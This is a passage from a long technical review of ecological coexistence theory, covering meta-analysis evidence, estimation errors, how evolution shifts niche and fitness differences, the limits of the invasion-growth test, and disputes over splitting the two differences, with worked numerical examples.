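| Relative nonlinearity of competition | 35 | 49% | 33% to 65% |
| Variation-independent mechanisms | 62 | 79% | 62% to 90% |

Half is also the right baseline for variation-independent mechanisms, which combine constant niche differences with constant fitness differences. Without niche differences, a fitness difference between two species would help one and harm the other, so these mechanisms would help half of the species. The 79% share is therefore good evidence that species often have niche differences that do not depend on fluctuations.

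Adler and colleagues also consider the evidence for the storage effect solid. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for variation-independent mechanisms, because the 95% interval just includes 50%. The 90% interval (53% to 82%) does not. Relative nonlinearity was as likely to harm a rare species as to help it.

These percentages do not measure how large a disadvantage each mechanism offsets. The closest evidence comes from cases in which a mechanism was strong enough to switch a species between decline and growth. Adler and colleagues found 11 such cases for the storage effect, which helped the species in nine of them. They found eight for relative nonlinearity, which helped the species in seven, but all eight came from two studies.

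Few studies measured other mechanisms. Three examined the storage effect across space and two examined natural enemies. None measured fitness-density covariance, which Adler and colleagues suspect may be the strongest stabilizing mechanism in many communities. Nearly half of the studies (41) examined grassland or other herbaceous plants, and 33 of those used annuals. Only a handful examined forests, which inspired much of the theory about natural enemies.

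Most of the 61 studies of niche and fitness differences examined what makes the two quantities larger or smaller. Experiments on soil microbes confirmed that a plant's own microbes can harm it more than they harm its competitors, which creates a niche difference. But the microbes often favoured one species so strongly that the fitness difference outweighed the niche difference. The nine studies of water supply found no consistent effect.

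Adler and colleagues conclude that evolutionary distance is more closely linked to fitness differences than to niche differences. They cite the studies of Californian plants and algae as evidence, although Narwani and colleagues found no link between evolutionary distance and either kind of difference in the algae.

### Errors that make coexistence look safer

Ecologists often cannot control the density of long-lived species, so they must estimate competition from plants at their existing densities. Adler and colleagues describe three sources of error that mainly affect such data.

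The first error is miscounting competitors. Suppose that two plots each hold six adults and produce six young, but an observer counts eight adults in one plot and four in the other. The plot that looks crowded seems to produce 0.75 young per adult and the sparse one 1.5, so the species seems to limit itself although the plots did not differ. Random miscounts of other species hide their effects by blurring the relationship between their numbers and the damage they do.

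A second error comes from leaving out something that affects both a plant and its neighbours, such as moisture. Everything grows well in a damp hollow, so plants with many neighbours also produce many seeds. Researchers who do not measure moisture therefore underestimate competition, and competitors can even appear to help each other.

Seeds that arrive from outside a small plot cause the third error, as they did in the early comparisons of forest plots. If each adult leaves one young plant and five more grow from outside seeds, a plot with five adults seems to produce two young per adult, while a plot with 50 adults seems to produce only 1.1.

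Niche overlap looks too small when an experiment overestimates competition within species or underestimates competition between them. Suppose two species harm each other as much as they harm themselves, so their overlap is 1 and any fitness disadvantage would eliminate the weaker one. If the experiment overestimates competition within species by 10% and underestimates competition between them by 10%, the estimated overlap is 0.82. The weaker species then seems able to survive a 1.2-fold disadvantage.

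Researchers could catch such errors by testing a fitted model on new data, but few have done so. Of 64 studies that fitted a model, 49 did not check it, nine checked it against the data used to fit it, and six used independent data. Adler and colleagues, many of whose own papers are among the 84, recommend removing a species from some plots, or growing it alone, and checking whether the model predicts the result.

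Choosing the wrong model can also decide the answer in advance. In a 2015 study, Chu and Adler left out terms that let competition vary from year to year, because standard statistical criteria favoured the simpler model. They later realised that the storage effect cannot operate in a model without those terms, so they had in effect assumed it was zero. Adler and colleagues now think it would have been better to keep the terms and report the extra uncertainty. This partly conflicts with Terry and Armitage's 2023 recommendation that ecologists compare several models and select the best-supported one.

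### Short experiments on pairs

Sowing plants at known densities avoids most of these errors, but such experiments usually last a year or two, cover a small area and test species two at a time. They leave out most of the benefit that a rare species might get from variable weather, patchy soil or enemies that build up slowly, so they can make coexistence look harder than it is.

Van Dyke and colleagues predicted that 11 of their 15 species pairs could coexist in at least one of the two rainfall treatments. When they extended the analysis to groups of three, only 4 of 20 could, and no group of four or more could coexist in either treatment. Yet surveys of the area around their plots have recorded 55 species of annual plants.

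## How evolution changes niche and fitness differences

Competitors sometimes evolve fast enough to change the balance between them within a few dozen generations, so competition coefficients measured in one season may not hold later. Evolution can change the niche difference, the fitness difference or both, and can therefore save a weaker competitor or eliminate it.

### Avoiding a competitor or taking its food

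In the example of the two seed-eating birds, a rare bird of species 1 gets 2.2 units of food, nearly all of it from small seeds that species 2 leaves uneaten. A variant that eats small seeds at a rate of 3.5 instead of 3, and large seeds at 0.5 instead of 1, gets 2.5 units, so selection favours it. As the variant spreads, the niche overlap falls from 0.6 to 0.45. Species 1's fitness disadvantage grows from 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold, but the largest disadvantage it can survive grows more, from 1.67-fold to 2.2-fold. Biologists call this divergence between competitors character displacement.

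The uneaten small seeds also favour any bird of species 2 that can eat them. A variant that takes small seeds at a rate of 1.5 and large ones at 2.5 gets 1.3 units, compared with 1 for the usual form. If this variant takes over, the overlap rises to 0.76. Species 1 then has a 1.6-fold disadvantage but can survive only a 1.3-fold one, so it dies out. This is an example of the evolution of competitive ability, in which a species becomes better at taking what both species need.

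The best-known evidence for character displacement comes from David Lack's description of Galápagos finches, in which two species may look much alike where they live apart but differ markedly where they live together. William Brown and Edward O. Wilson proposed in 1956 that such species usually diverge after they meet. Anderson and Matute (2025), in *Secondary Sympatry as a Sorting Process*, discuss another explanation, species sorting. Pairs that were too similar when they met may have failed to coexist, so only pairs that already differed still live together. To demonstrate character displacement, researchers must therefore show that the species changed after they met.

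Competitive ability also appears to evolve. *Evolution of competitive ability and the response to nutrient availability* compared plants of the grassland herb *Leontodon hispidus* from stock collected in 1995 with descendants collected in 2018. The descendants grew better under competition, possibly because a grass had become more dominant in their reserve in the meantime.

### Room to diverge

Whether species diverge depends partly on how much it costs them to leave the conditions that suit them best. Loeuille and Rohr (2026), in *Graphical Approach of the Interplay of Eco‐Evolutionary Dynamics and Coexistence*, cite a 2021 model by Pastore and colleagues that examines this question. Each species has an average value μ of one trait, such as beak size, and individuals vary around it with standard deviation σ. A species grows fastest when its trait value is 0, and individuals compete more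 strongly the more alike they are. The model gives

ρ = exp(−(μ1 − μ2)²/(ω² + 4σ²))

κ1/κ2 = (K1θ² − μ1² − σ²)/(K2θ² − μ2² − σ²)

Here ω is the trait distance over which competition fades, K is a species' growth potential at the best trait value, and θ is the breadth of the environment. In a broad environment, a species whose trait value moves away from 0 loses little growth.

Suppose σ = 1, ω = 3, K1 = 0.9 and K2 = 1, and the species start at −1 and 1. Their overlap is 0.74, so species 1, the weaker competitor, can survive a disadvantage of up to 1.36-fold. The table gives the state at the start and after evolution.

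| Environment | Trait values after evolution | Overlap, before and after | Disadvantage of species 1, before and after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad (θ = 5) | −2.4 and 0.6 | 0.74, 0.50 | 1.12-fold, 1.52-fold | Both persist |
| Narrow (θ = 2) | Both approach 0 | 0.74, close to 1 | 1.25-fold, 1.15-fold | Species 1 dies out |

In the broad environment, species 1 diverges more than its rival because it is rarer and so faces stronger competition from its rival than its rival does from it. It ends up less well adapted to the environment, but it could now survive a twofold disadvantage. In the narrow environment, both species evolve towards the same best trait value. This makes them more equal competitors but removes the niche difference that species 1 needs.

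Pastore and colleagues simulated many combinations of these values and found the same contrast between broad and narrow environments. Large simultaneous changes in overlap and fitness usually led to exclusion. They concluded that evolution often undermines coexistence by changing competitive differences. Their model includes only one trait, and species that can evolve in several independent traits may have more ways to diverge.

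Convergence is also unlikely to make species ecologically equivalent, as neutral theory assumes they are. Mark McPeek argued in 2019 that competition could do this, but Pásztor, Barabás and Meszéna reply in *Competitive exclusion and evolution* that convergence almost never does.

### Why selection differs between rare and common species

A rare species competes mostly with its rival and a common one mostly with its own members, so the same change in a trait can be useful in one species and harmful in the other.

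Loeuille and Rohr show how evolution affects coexistence on a diagram whose axes are two species' growth rates in an empty habitat, so each pair of species is a point. The competition coefficients define a cone, and the species can coexist if the point lies inside it. The nearer the point is to one edge, the closer one species is to extinction. Evolution can move the point by changing the growth rates, move the edges by changing the competition coefficients, or do both.

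In one case, a species can evolve to be less sensitive to crowding by its own members but grow more slowly in an empty habitat. Selection favours this change when the loss of growth is smaller than the reduction in sensitivity to crowding multiplied by the species' abundance.

In the opening Lotka–Volterra example, the abundances are 0.16 for species 1 and 0.94 for species 2. If α22 falls from 1 to 0.8, a member of species 2 gains 0.94 × 0.2 = 0.19, so selection favours the change even if it lowers intrinsic growth by 0.1. The same change in α11 would gain a member of species 1 only 0.03. Selection on species 1 instead favours a change that raises α11 to 1.2 and intrinsic growth by 0.05.

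| Which species evolves | Niche overlap | Largest disadvantage species 1 can survive | Its actual disadvantage | Its growth rate when rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 1.67-fold | 1.50-fold | 0.10 |
| Species 2 only | 0.67 | 1.49-fold | 1.51-fold | −0.01 |
| Species 1 only | 0.55 | 1.83-fold | 1.56-fold | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.61 | 1.63-fold | 1.57-fold | 0.04 |

If only the common species evolves, it fills the habitat more densely and the weaker species dies out, although the fitness difference hardly changes. If both species evolve, the weaker one survives.

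Selection acts on competition between individuals, so it does not necessarily make their species less likely to go extinct. In the second row, species 2's growth rate when rare falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Loeuille and Rohr found that evolution often makes the evolving species more vulnerable. In the extreme case, which theorists call evolutionary suicide, a species evolves traits that drive it to extinction.

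### Duckweeds in ponds

Hart, Turcotte and Levine (2019), in *Effects of rapid evolution on species coexistence*, tested how evolution changes competition as it happens. They used two duckweeds, *Lemna minor* and *Spirodela polyrhiza*, tiny floating plants that reproduce asexually every three to seven days. Each population was a mixture of genetically distinct lines, so it could evolve as some lines multiplied faster than others.

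Populations of the two species competed in experimental ponds for 10 to 15 generations. In one treatment they could adapt to each other. In the other, the researchers regularly replaced the competing plants with plants from single-species stock cultures, which undid any adaptation to the competitor. The researchers then compared how the populations grew in the two treatments.

Competition between two species changed which genetic lines were common. This evolution, mostly in one species, made the two species' abundances converge. Hart and colleagues attribute the convergence to a change in competitive ability and found no sign that the niche difference had grown. The fitness difference shrank, but the species would have coexisted even without evolution.

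In *An experimental test of the effects of rapid evolution on species coexistence*, a preliminary account of the experiment, Turcotte, Hart and Levine (2017) reported that most of the change was in *L. minor*. It evolved to grow twice as fast at low density but became more sensitive to crowding by both species, which cancelled the benefit. The inferior competitor gained as a result.

The duckweeds may have had little room for character displacement. Both need light, nitrogen and phosphorus, and neither can substitute one of these for another the way a bird can eat small seeds instead of large ones. Hart and colleagues note that theory predicts less niche divergence when species compete for essential resources.

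### A native grass, algae and bacteria

In California, the native grass *Vulpia microstachys* competes with an invasive European grass, *Bromus hordeaceus*. Loeuille and Rohr describe a 2020 study in which Germain and colleagues found that the native had evolved greater competitive ability since the invasion, without any clear change in its visible traits. The conference abstract *The evolutionary ecology of species coexistence* reports that this evolution is saving declining native populations from exclusion, a process called evolutionary rescue, but not through greater niche differences. The researchers compared populations that had lived with the invader with populations that had not, so the conclusion assumes that the two groups were alike before the invasion.

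Evolution had the opposite effect on microscopic algae in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics between multiple competitors reduce phytoplankton coexistence*. The same species of *Amphidinium* dominated whether the algae had previously evolved alone or with several competitors, but it dominated more strongly among algae that had evolved together. Competition had widened the fitness differences.

A species can also lose the ability to coexist by evolving without its partner. *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* studied a stable pair of microbes that included the bacterium *Lactobacillus plantarum*. When *L. plantarum* evolved alone, some of its populations could no longer coexist with the other species.

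### Becoming a better competitor when rare

A species that evolves to compete better when rare and worse when common gains an advantage from rarity even if its niche does not change. Yamamichi, Gibbs and Levine (2022), in *Integrating eco-evolutionary dynamics and modern coexistence theory*, extended Chesson's formulas to cover this case. They use the species' competition coefficients after one has adapted to being common and the other to being rare.

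In the simplest example, species 1 has two genetic types. Type A outcompetes type B within species 1 because it copes better with competition from its own species. Type B competes better against species 2 and excludes it, whereas species 2 excludes type A.

| Competition coefficients used | Niche overlap | Fitness ratio (κ1/κ2) | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species 1 consists of type A, as when it is common | 1.15 | 0.65 | Species 2 excludes species 1 |
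| Species 1 consists of type B, as when it is rare | 0.61 | 2.45 | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| Species 1 is type A when common and type B when rare | 0.43 | 1.73 | Both persist |

When species 1 is common, type A takes over within it, and a rare species 2 can grow at 0.25 per unit of time. When species 2 is common, type B takes over within species 1, which then grows at 0.75. The two species therefore take turns increasing and decreasing.

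Yamamichi and colleagues express the new niche difference as −ln ρ and split it into two parts. The first is the average of the niche differences in the first two rows, here 0.18. The second is half the increase in species 1's log fitness ratio as the species goes from common to rare, here 0.66. They add up to 0.84, which corresponds to the overlap of 0.43. The second part raises the largest disadvantage the weaker competitor can survive from 1.2-fold to 2.3-fold.

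Richard Lankau and Sharon Strauss found a trade-off of this kind in a mustard plant that makes toxins against other species, but does worse against its own kind as a result. In a 2011 model based on such plants, David Vasseur and colleagues found cycles in which both species persisted. At every point in the cycle that Yamamichi and colleagues showed, the coefficients at that moment predict that one species will exclude the other. An ecologist who measured the plants in a single season would therefore wrongly conclude that they cannot coexist.

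Yamamichi and colleagues recommend letting each species adapt to being rare and to being common before measuring competition. The duckweed experiment instead compared plants that had adapted to growing with their own species with plants that had adapted to growing in a mixture of species. That design shows how evolution changes competition, but it may miss coexistence that depends on species adapting differently when rare than when common.

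### Enough variation, in time

A declining species can evolve only if some of its members already differ in a useful, heritable way or if a useful mutation arises before the species disappears. In the model with two types, suppose species 1 has 10,000 individuals when species 2 becomes dominant. Type A shrinks at a rate of 0.75 per unit of time, and type B grows at the same rate. If 1% of species 1 is type B, the population falls to about 2,000 before it recovers. If only one individual is type B, the population falls to about 200 before it recovers, provided that individual's descendants survive. If there are no type B individuals, only one member of the species is left after about 12 units of time.

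Large populations keep useful variants longer. While species 1 is common, type B declines at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time. If it starts at 1% of the population, it falls to one individual after about 18 units of time in a population of 10,000 and after about 37 in a population of a million. A small population also produces fewer new mutations. Yamamichi and colleagues warn that chance may eliminate a rare species before it adapts, so they treat their result as an upper limit on how much evolution could help it.

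The weaker competitor must also evolve quickly enough to avoid exclusion. The stronger competitor evolves too, and if it has shorter generations, it can adapt many times while the declining species adapts once. This gap would be even wider between people and AI systems that developers can replace within months. Even fast-breeding species may not adapt in time. In *Evolution Under Competition Increases Population Production*, four species of algae, which divide about once a day, grew for up to 17 weeks, and one was outcompeted.

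Some organisms can adjust without evolving. *Phenotypic plasticity promotes species coexistence* (2022) found that two aquatic plants changed their traits in response to each other. These changes required no genetic change and allowed the plants to coexist where theory otherwise predicted exclusion.

Finally, coexistence may depend on a trade-off that prevents one type from being best at everything. If type B also won within species 1, that species would consist only of type B, and species 2 would disappear for good. Among the birds, the variant of species 2 that eats more small seeds gets 1.3 units of food when species 2 is alone. If its more versatile beak raised the food it needs from 1 unit to more than 1.3, the variant could not spread, and species 1 would keep its food supply.

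Such a drawback can disappear when conditions change. Loeuille and Rohr discuss plants whose toxins repel most insects but attract a few specialists. In a region without those specialists, an invading plant can evolve more toxins without this drawback. It then needs fewer of its other defences, such as tough tissue, and can put more resources into growth. This makes it a stronger competitor and brings its native rivals closer to extinction.

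## Where the invasion test fails and how it was repaired

Enemies, refuges, good years or its own evolution can help a weaker competitor, and ecologists usually judge that help by asking whether the species increases when rare. This test goes back to Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins, who wrote in 1967 that a community can keep all its species if each one increases from near zero while the others are at the abundances they would reach without it. Michael Turelli developed the idea for fluctuating environments in 1978.

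The invasion test lets ecologists study one species at a time. Five competing species in a variable climate affect each other in too many ways to follow, but a rare species barely affects the others. An ecologist can therefore treat it as a single population growing in conditions set by the others, then repeat the calculation for each species. In 2019, Tess Grainger and colleagues called the test "a common currency for ecological research." Biologists use the same reasoning to ask whether a mutation or an epidemic will spread.

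Mathematicians have proved that the test works for two competitors under fairly general conditions. If both species have positive invasion growth rates, the community is permanent, meaning that each species eventually rises above some minimum abundance and returns there even after a rare disaster kills most of its members. *Persistence in fluctuating environments for interacting structured populations* (2013) extends the guarantee to randomly varying environments. According to *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, the guarantee requires that each species' growth per individual only falls as either species becomes more common. The mathematics also assumes infinitely large populations, which rules out extinction through chance deaths.

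### Species that need numbers to grow

Some species grow more slowly when they are scarce. Plants may be too scattered to attract pollinators, and animals may fail to find mates or defend themselves. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, and a strong one if a population below some threshold shrinks even without competitors.

Suppose a species' growth rate per individual is (1 − N)(N − 0.2), where N is its abundance. Alone, it settles at 1 if it starts above 0.2 and dies out if it starts below. Suppose also that a competitor with constant abundance lowers this growth rate by a fixed amount.

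| Growth rate lost to the competitor | Abundance at which the species settles | Abundance below which it dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| More than 0.16 | none | it always dies out |

The species fails the invasion test in every row, including the first, because its growth rate when rare is −0.2 or lower. Yet it can live beside a moderate competitor indefinitely if nothing makes it too rare. With a loss of 0.07, it recovers from a disaster that kills half its members but not from one that kills 70%. With a loss of 0.15, a disaster that kills 30% eliminates it.

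The species also disappears more abruptly than a weak competitor in the Lotka–Volterra model, whose abundance shrinks smoothly to zero as its rival grows stronger. This species' abundance falls only to 0.6 as the loss approaches 0.16, and any further increase in the loss makes the population collapse.

Allee effects can also make the test too optimistic. *Building modern coexistence theory from the ground up* (Spaak and Schreiber, 2023) describes a model by Gil and colleagues in which two competing species learn about predators by watching each other. A few newcomers of either species do well among many residents of the other, because the residents reveal where the danger is. Both invasion growth rates can therefore be positive. But if both species become rare at once, neither has enough neighbours to learn from, and predators eliminate both.

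In this case, growth rates must also be calculated in an empty habitat. If neither species can increase there, the community is not permanent, although both species may persist as long as they stay common. In their 2026 review, Adler and colleagues say that the standard theory applies unchanged when an Allee effect is too weak to make the invasion growth rate negative. For strong Allee effects, they cite a 2025 paper by Walker and Gilbert and say that the theory needs only slight modification. In the example above, the species certainly declines near zero, so it is more useful to test whether it increases from the lowest abundance it is likely to reach.

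### Rock–paper–scissors competition

Testing whether a species can invade a larger community requires all the others to be at their usual abundances, but they may be unable to live together without that species. Even a predator and its only prey pose this problem. The predator would starve without the prey, so an ecologist cannot test whether the prey would invade.

The same problem arises among competitors. Suppose paper excludes rock, scissors exclude paper and rock excludes scissors. Each species harms its own members at a strength of 1, the species it beats at 1.3 and the species that beats it at 0.5, and all three grow at a rate of 1 in an empty habitat. Testing paper requires a community of rock and scissors, but rock eliminates scissors, so only single-species communities are available for the test. In a community of rock, paper grows at a rate of 0.5 and scissors shrink at 0.3. The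 other two communities follow the same pattern.

All three species can coexist in this example, each at an abundance of about 0.36. If each species' competitive effect on the one it beats is 1.6 instead of 1.3, the losing species declines at a rate of 0.6 and the three no longer coexist. Every growth rate has the same sign in both cases, so the signs alone don't determine whether the species coexist.

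In the second case the species take turns dominating. Scissors decline at a rate of 0.6 while rock dominates and recover at only 0.5 while paper dominates, so paper's turn lasts 1.2 times as long as rock's. Each turn is longer than the last, and each species falls to lower numbers each time it declines. In any finite population one species eventually dies out, and one of the remaining two then excludes the other.

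Josef Hofbauer found a condition in 1981 that can settle such cases. Each species receives a fixed positive weight. If the weighted sum of the growth rates is positive in every community that lacks at least one species, the full community is permanent. With equal weights, the sum for a community of rock alone is proportional to 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in the first case and 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 in the second.

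### Invasion graphs

Hofbauer and Sebastian Schreiber published a more general method in 2022. They list every set of species that can persist together, including the empty habitat, and calculate the growth rate of each missing species in each set. They then build an invasion graph by drawing an arrow from one community to another if every species gained could increase in the old community and every species lost would decline in the new one. If the arrows never form a loop, the full community is permanent exactly when each incomplete community can be invaded by at least one of its missing species.

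In one of the four outcomes for two competitors, species 2 excludes species 1 (α12 = 1.1 and α21 = 0.4). Species 3 now joins them, competing moderately with species 2 (0.5 in both directions) and hardly at all with species 1 (0.1 in both directions). The table gives the growth rate of each missing species.

| Community | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty habitat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
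| Species 1 alone | present | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Species 2 alone | −0.1 | present | 0.5 |
| Species 3 alone | 0.9 | 0.5 | present |
| Species 1 and 3 | present | 0.18 | present |
| Species 2 and 3 | 0.2 | present | present |

The table has no row for species 1 and 2 together because they cannot coexist, so the original test cannot be applied to species 3. The invasion graph omits this pair.

An arrow runs from species 1 alone to species 2 alone, because species 2 can invade and species 1 cannot return. No arrow runs from species 1 alone to the community of species 2 and 3, because species 1 can return to that community. All the other arrows lead to larger communities, so the graph has no loops. Every row contains a positive number, so all three species coexist. They settle at abundances of 0.4, 0.48 and 0.72.

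Species 1 survives here, although species 2 would exclude it if only the two competed. Species 3 keeps species 2 at about half the abundance it would reach alone, which lets species 1 persist. If species 3 disappeared for good, species 1 would eventually decline at a rate of 0.1, halving about every seven units of time.

Spaak and Schreiber applied the method to measurements from six competing plant species. In pairs, species 6 excluded species 5, and species 4 excluded species 6. The graph nevertheless had a single end point, at which species 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 all coexisted. Species 5 could not invade a community of species 1, 2 and 6, but it could once species 4 had joined, mainly because species 4 increased species 5's niche difference. Only species 3 was excluded, which Spaak and Schreiber attributed to too small a niche difference rather than poor competitive ability.

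The graphs also show invaders that succeed at first and then disappear. In one of Spaak and Schreiber's examples, a predator has a positive invasion growth rate in a community of three competitors, two of which it eats. The predator weakens those two, the third competitor then excludes them, and the predator starves.

For a community of ten species, the method can require up to 5,120 invasion growth rates. That is far more than anyone could measure directly, so researchers must calculate them from a fitted model. The mathematics also covers only some of the graphs that contain loops, and rock–paper–scissors competition always produces a loop.

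### A positive average growth rate and a short survival

Random variation can make averages misleading. Suppose a population multiplies by either 1.5 or 0.6 each year with equal odds. Its expected size grows by 5% a year, reaching about 130 times its starting size after a century. But a typical population has 50 good years and 50 bad ones, and shrinks to about 0.5% of its starting size. Lewontin and Cohen (1969) showed in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* that expected population size can grow without limit while extinction becomes almost certain.

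Invasion growth rates avoid this error because ecologists average the logarithm of growth, and that average is negative in this example. But the calculation still lets a population recover from any loss, however large, and assumes that the population lasts long enough to experience every kind of year in its usual proportion. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* gives the example of a maple whose growth rate might take 500,000 years to settle to its long-run value.

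Pande, Fung and colleagues (2020), in *Mean growth rate when rare is not a reliable metric for persistence*, tested how well the size of the invasion growth rate predicts survival. They simulated the lottery model and a model of forest dynamics, varying how strongly the environment fluctuated and how long each state lasted. Communities with the same invasion growth rate had different average times to extinction. In some cases a species was more likely to die out when its invasion growth rate was higher.

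This can happen because the fluctuations that produce the storage effect also push populations to dangerously low numbers. *Stochasticity-induced stabilization in ecology and evolution* (Dean and Shnerb, 2020) derives formulas for two equal competitors in the lottery model when fluctuations are weak. Let the logarithm of one species' birth rate relative to the other's be σ or −σ each year, with equal odds. As before, d is the fraction of adults that die. The invasion growth rate per generation is about σ²(1 − d)/2, so doubling σ quadruples it. But the chance that a rare species becomes established depends only on d, because larger fluctuations help and harm it equally.

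| | 20% of adults die each year | 50% die |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rate relative to the rival, in good and bad years | 1.22 and 0.82 (σ = 0.2) | 1.35 and 0.74 (σ = 0.3) |
| Invasion growth rate per generation | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| Chance of becoming established, starting at twice the abundance at which the species dies out | 94% | 50% |
| Effect of a tenfold larger community on the time to extinction | 10,000 times as long | 10 times as long |

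The species in the second column has the higher growth rate but is much less secure. Its abundance swings more widely, and once it is very rare, another run of bad years can eliminate it before it recovers.

Ellner, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Comment on Pande et al. (2020)*, accepted these findings but argued that the sign of the growth rate still matters most. They simulated a lottery model in which one species typically produced about 5% fewer young than the other and half the adults died each year. When the standard deviation of log birth rates was 0.2, the weaker species had an invasion growth rate of −0.015 and soon died out. At 0.6 its growth rate was 0.06 and the species persisted much longer. At 1.5 its growth rate reached 0.39, but Ellner and colleagues doubted that the species was any safer, because it recovered from low numbers faster but also fell to them more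 often.

Ellner and colleagues also compared communities of different sizes. A larger community delays extinction only slightly when the growth rate is negative, but much more when it is positive. In a model of annual plants, where random births and deaths were the main danger, even a growth rate of 0.03 gave very long survival in all but the smallest communities. They therefore recommend first identifying the mechanisms that make the growth rate positive.

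Pande, Fung and colleagues (2020), in *Invasion growth rate and its relevance to persistence*, agreed that the sign of the invasion growth rate is important, but questioned whether its size adds much once the sign is known. Their objection is strongest when fluctuations themselves maintain coexistence, because anything that strengthens the fluctuations changes both the growth rate and the risk of extinction. Ellner and colleagues have a strong case when a community is large, or when a mechanism such as a difference in diet raises the growth rate without increasing fluctuations in abundance. Even then, they note, a mechanism can shorten survival if it raises the growth rate but lowers the species' average numbers.

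### What a positive growth rate promises a small population

Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb (2022), in *Quantifying invasibility*, give a formula for the chance that a small population becomes established when fluctuations are modest. If the community is very large, it reduces to

1 − (1 + nVe/Vd)^(−2r/Ve)

Here n is the starting number of individuals and r is the invasion growth rate. Ve is the variance in yearly growth caused by conditions that affect the whole population, such as drought, and Vd is the variance caused by individual luck in surviving and breeding. The table gives the results for r = 0.01 a year and Vd = 1.

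| Standard deviation of yearly growth | 10 individuals | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 14% | 17% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 32% | 13% | 30% | 54% | 71% |

Every population in the table passes the invasion test with the same growth rate, yet their chances of success range from 13% to almost 100%. If the growth rate were negative, none of them would have any chance of lasting success. A higher growth rate improves the chances if the fluctuations stay the same. With a standard deviation of 32%, raising the growth rate r from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the chance of success for a population of 50 from 30% to 97%.

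Weak competitors are often rare even after they become established. Species 1 in the opening example has the same growth rate of 0.01 when α12 is 0.99, and it would number only about 170 in a habitat that could hold 10,000 if it lived there alone. In a habitat for 1,000, it would number about 17, and a single bad winter could kill them all.

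## Disputes over the split itself, 2017 to 2026

Ecologists who accept the invasion test still disagree about what they learn by dividing its result into a niche difference and a fitness difference. Barabás and colleagues find the two ideas useful when used carefully, but object that ecologists often simplify them to justify false claims. One is that stabilization always increases when competition between species weakens relative to competition within them. Another is that Chesson's theory proves that species can coexist stably however similar they are.

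### Changing one competition coefficient

Niche overlap is √(α12 α21 / (α11 α22)) and the fitness ratio is √(α21 α22 / (α11 α12)), so both depend on all four α's. Doubling any one α multiplies or divides each quantity by √2. The table shows the opening example with one α changed at a time.

| Change | Niche overlap | Largest disadvantage species 1 can survive | Its actual disadvantage | Its growth rate when rare |
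|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.67-fold | 1.50-fold | 0.10 |
| Species 1 harms species 2 less (α21 falls from 0.4 to 0.1) | 0.30 | 3.33-fold | 3.00-fold | 0.10 |
| Species 2 harms species 1 less (α12 falls from 0.9 to 0.6) | 0.49 | 2.04-fold | 1.22-fold | 0.40 |

When species 1 becomes less harmful to its rival, the overlap halves, but species 1 grows no faster when rare, because that growth depends only on α12/α22, which has not changed. If α12 were 1.1, species 1 would die out once it became rare, whatever the value of α21. With α21 at 0.01, the overlap would be only 0.10, which looks like almost complete separation, but species 1 would have a 10.5-fold disadvantage and could survive at most a 9.5-fold one.

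Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, traced the same problem to the biology behind the α's. In one version of MacArthur's model, each species has a favourite resource μ and eats others within a niche width σ. The abundance of resources follows a bell curve of width ω that peaks at 0. The formulas become

ρ = exp(−(μ1 − μ2)²/(4σ²))

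κ1/κ2 = exp(−(μ1² − μ2²)/(2(σ² + ω²)))

A change in one species' favourite resource, or in σ, normally changes both the niche difference and the fitness ratio. A change in ω changes only the fitness ratio. Otherwise, one of the two stays constant only if several quantities change together in exact proportions. Song and colleagues conclude that niche and fitness differences are "aggregated effects" of a biological change and should not be treated as separate causes of coexistence.

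*Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* defends the split against this argument. It argues that ecology and evolution also depend on each other, yet biologists can usefully discuss one at a time. Ecologists had long known that the two formulas share the same coefficients, and they plot two quantities on separate axes to see how they are related. This is a fair defence of the measurements, but it does not justify the inference that a larger niche difference means better protection for the weaker species, which the second row of the table contradicts.

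### How similar two species can be

The formulas can also test the claim about similar species. Let σ = 1 and ω = 2, and suppose both species start with a favourite resource of 1. Species 2 then shifts towards the most abundant resource, at 0.

| Favourite resource of species 2 | Largest disadvantage species 1 can survive | Its actual disadvantage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | Drift |
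| 0.9 | 0.25% | 1.9% | Species 1 dies out |
| 0.7 | 2.3% | 5.2% | Species 1 dies out |
| 0.4 | 9.4% | 8.8% | Both persist |
| 0 | 28% | 11% | Both persist |

A small shift in one species' preferred resource changes the fitness ratio in proportion to the shift, but it reduces the overlap only in proportion to the square of the shift, because overlap is greatest when the species are identical and a curve is flat at its maximum. A shift a tenth as large therefore gives a tenth of the fitness difference but only a hundredth of the niche difference. In this example the two species coexist only if the second prefers a resource below 0.43 or above 2.33. Arbitrarily similar species can coexist only in special cases, such as when their preferred resources lie at equal distances on either side of the resource peak.

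This result also counts against the 2007 proposal by Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine that niche-based and neutral coexistence form a continuum. Identical species drift and sufficiently different ones coexist, but between these cases one species excludes the other. Song and colleagues allow an exception for small communities, where drift outweighs any competitive advantage smaller than one divided by the effective number of individuals. If species 2 preferred 0.99, for instance, its advantage would be 0.2%, and a community of fewer than about 500 individuals would behave almost neutrally.

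### Different measures with the same names

In Chesson's own work, "stabilization" can mean either a lower ρ or a community's average adjusted invasion growth rate. For two species, Song and colleagues give this average as

(1 − ρ)(κ1 + κ2)/2

The community average depends on the fitnesses as well as the overlap, so the two measures can give conflicting results. In the earlier seed-eating bird example, a predator rescued species 1 by raising species 2's food requirement from 1 unit to 2. The overlap stayed at 0.6, but the community average fell from 0.28 to 0.22. If the birds' diets had also separated slightly, reducing the overlap to 0.55, the average would still have fallen, to 0.25. By this measure, stabilization can therefore decrease even when competition between species has weakened relative to competition within them.

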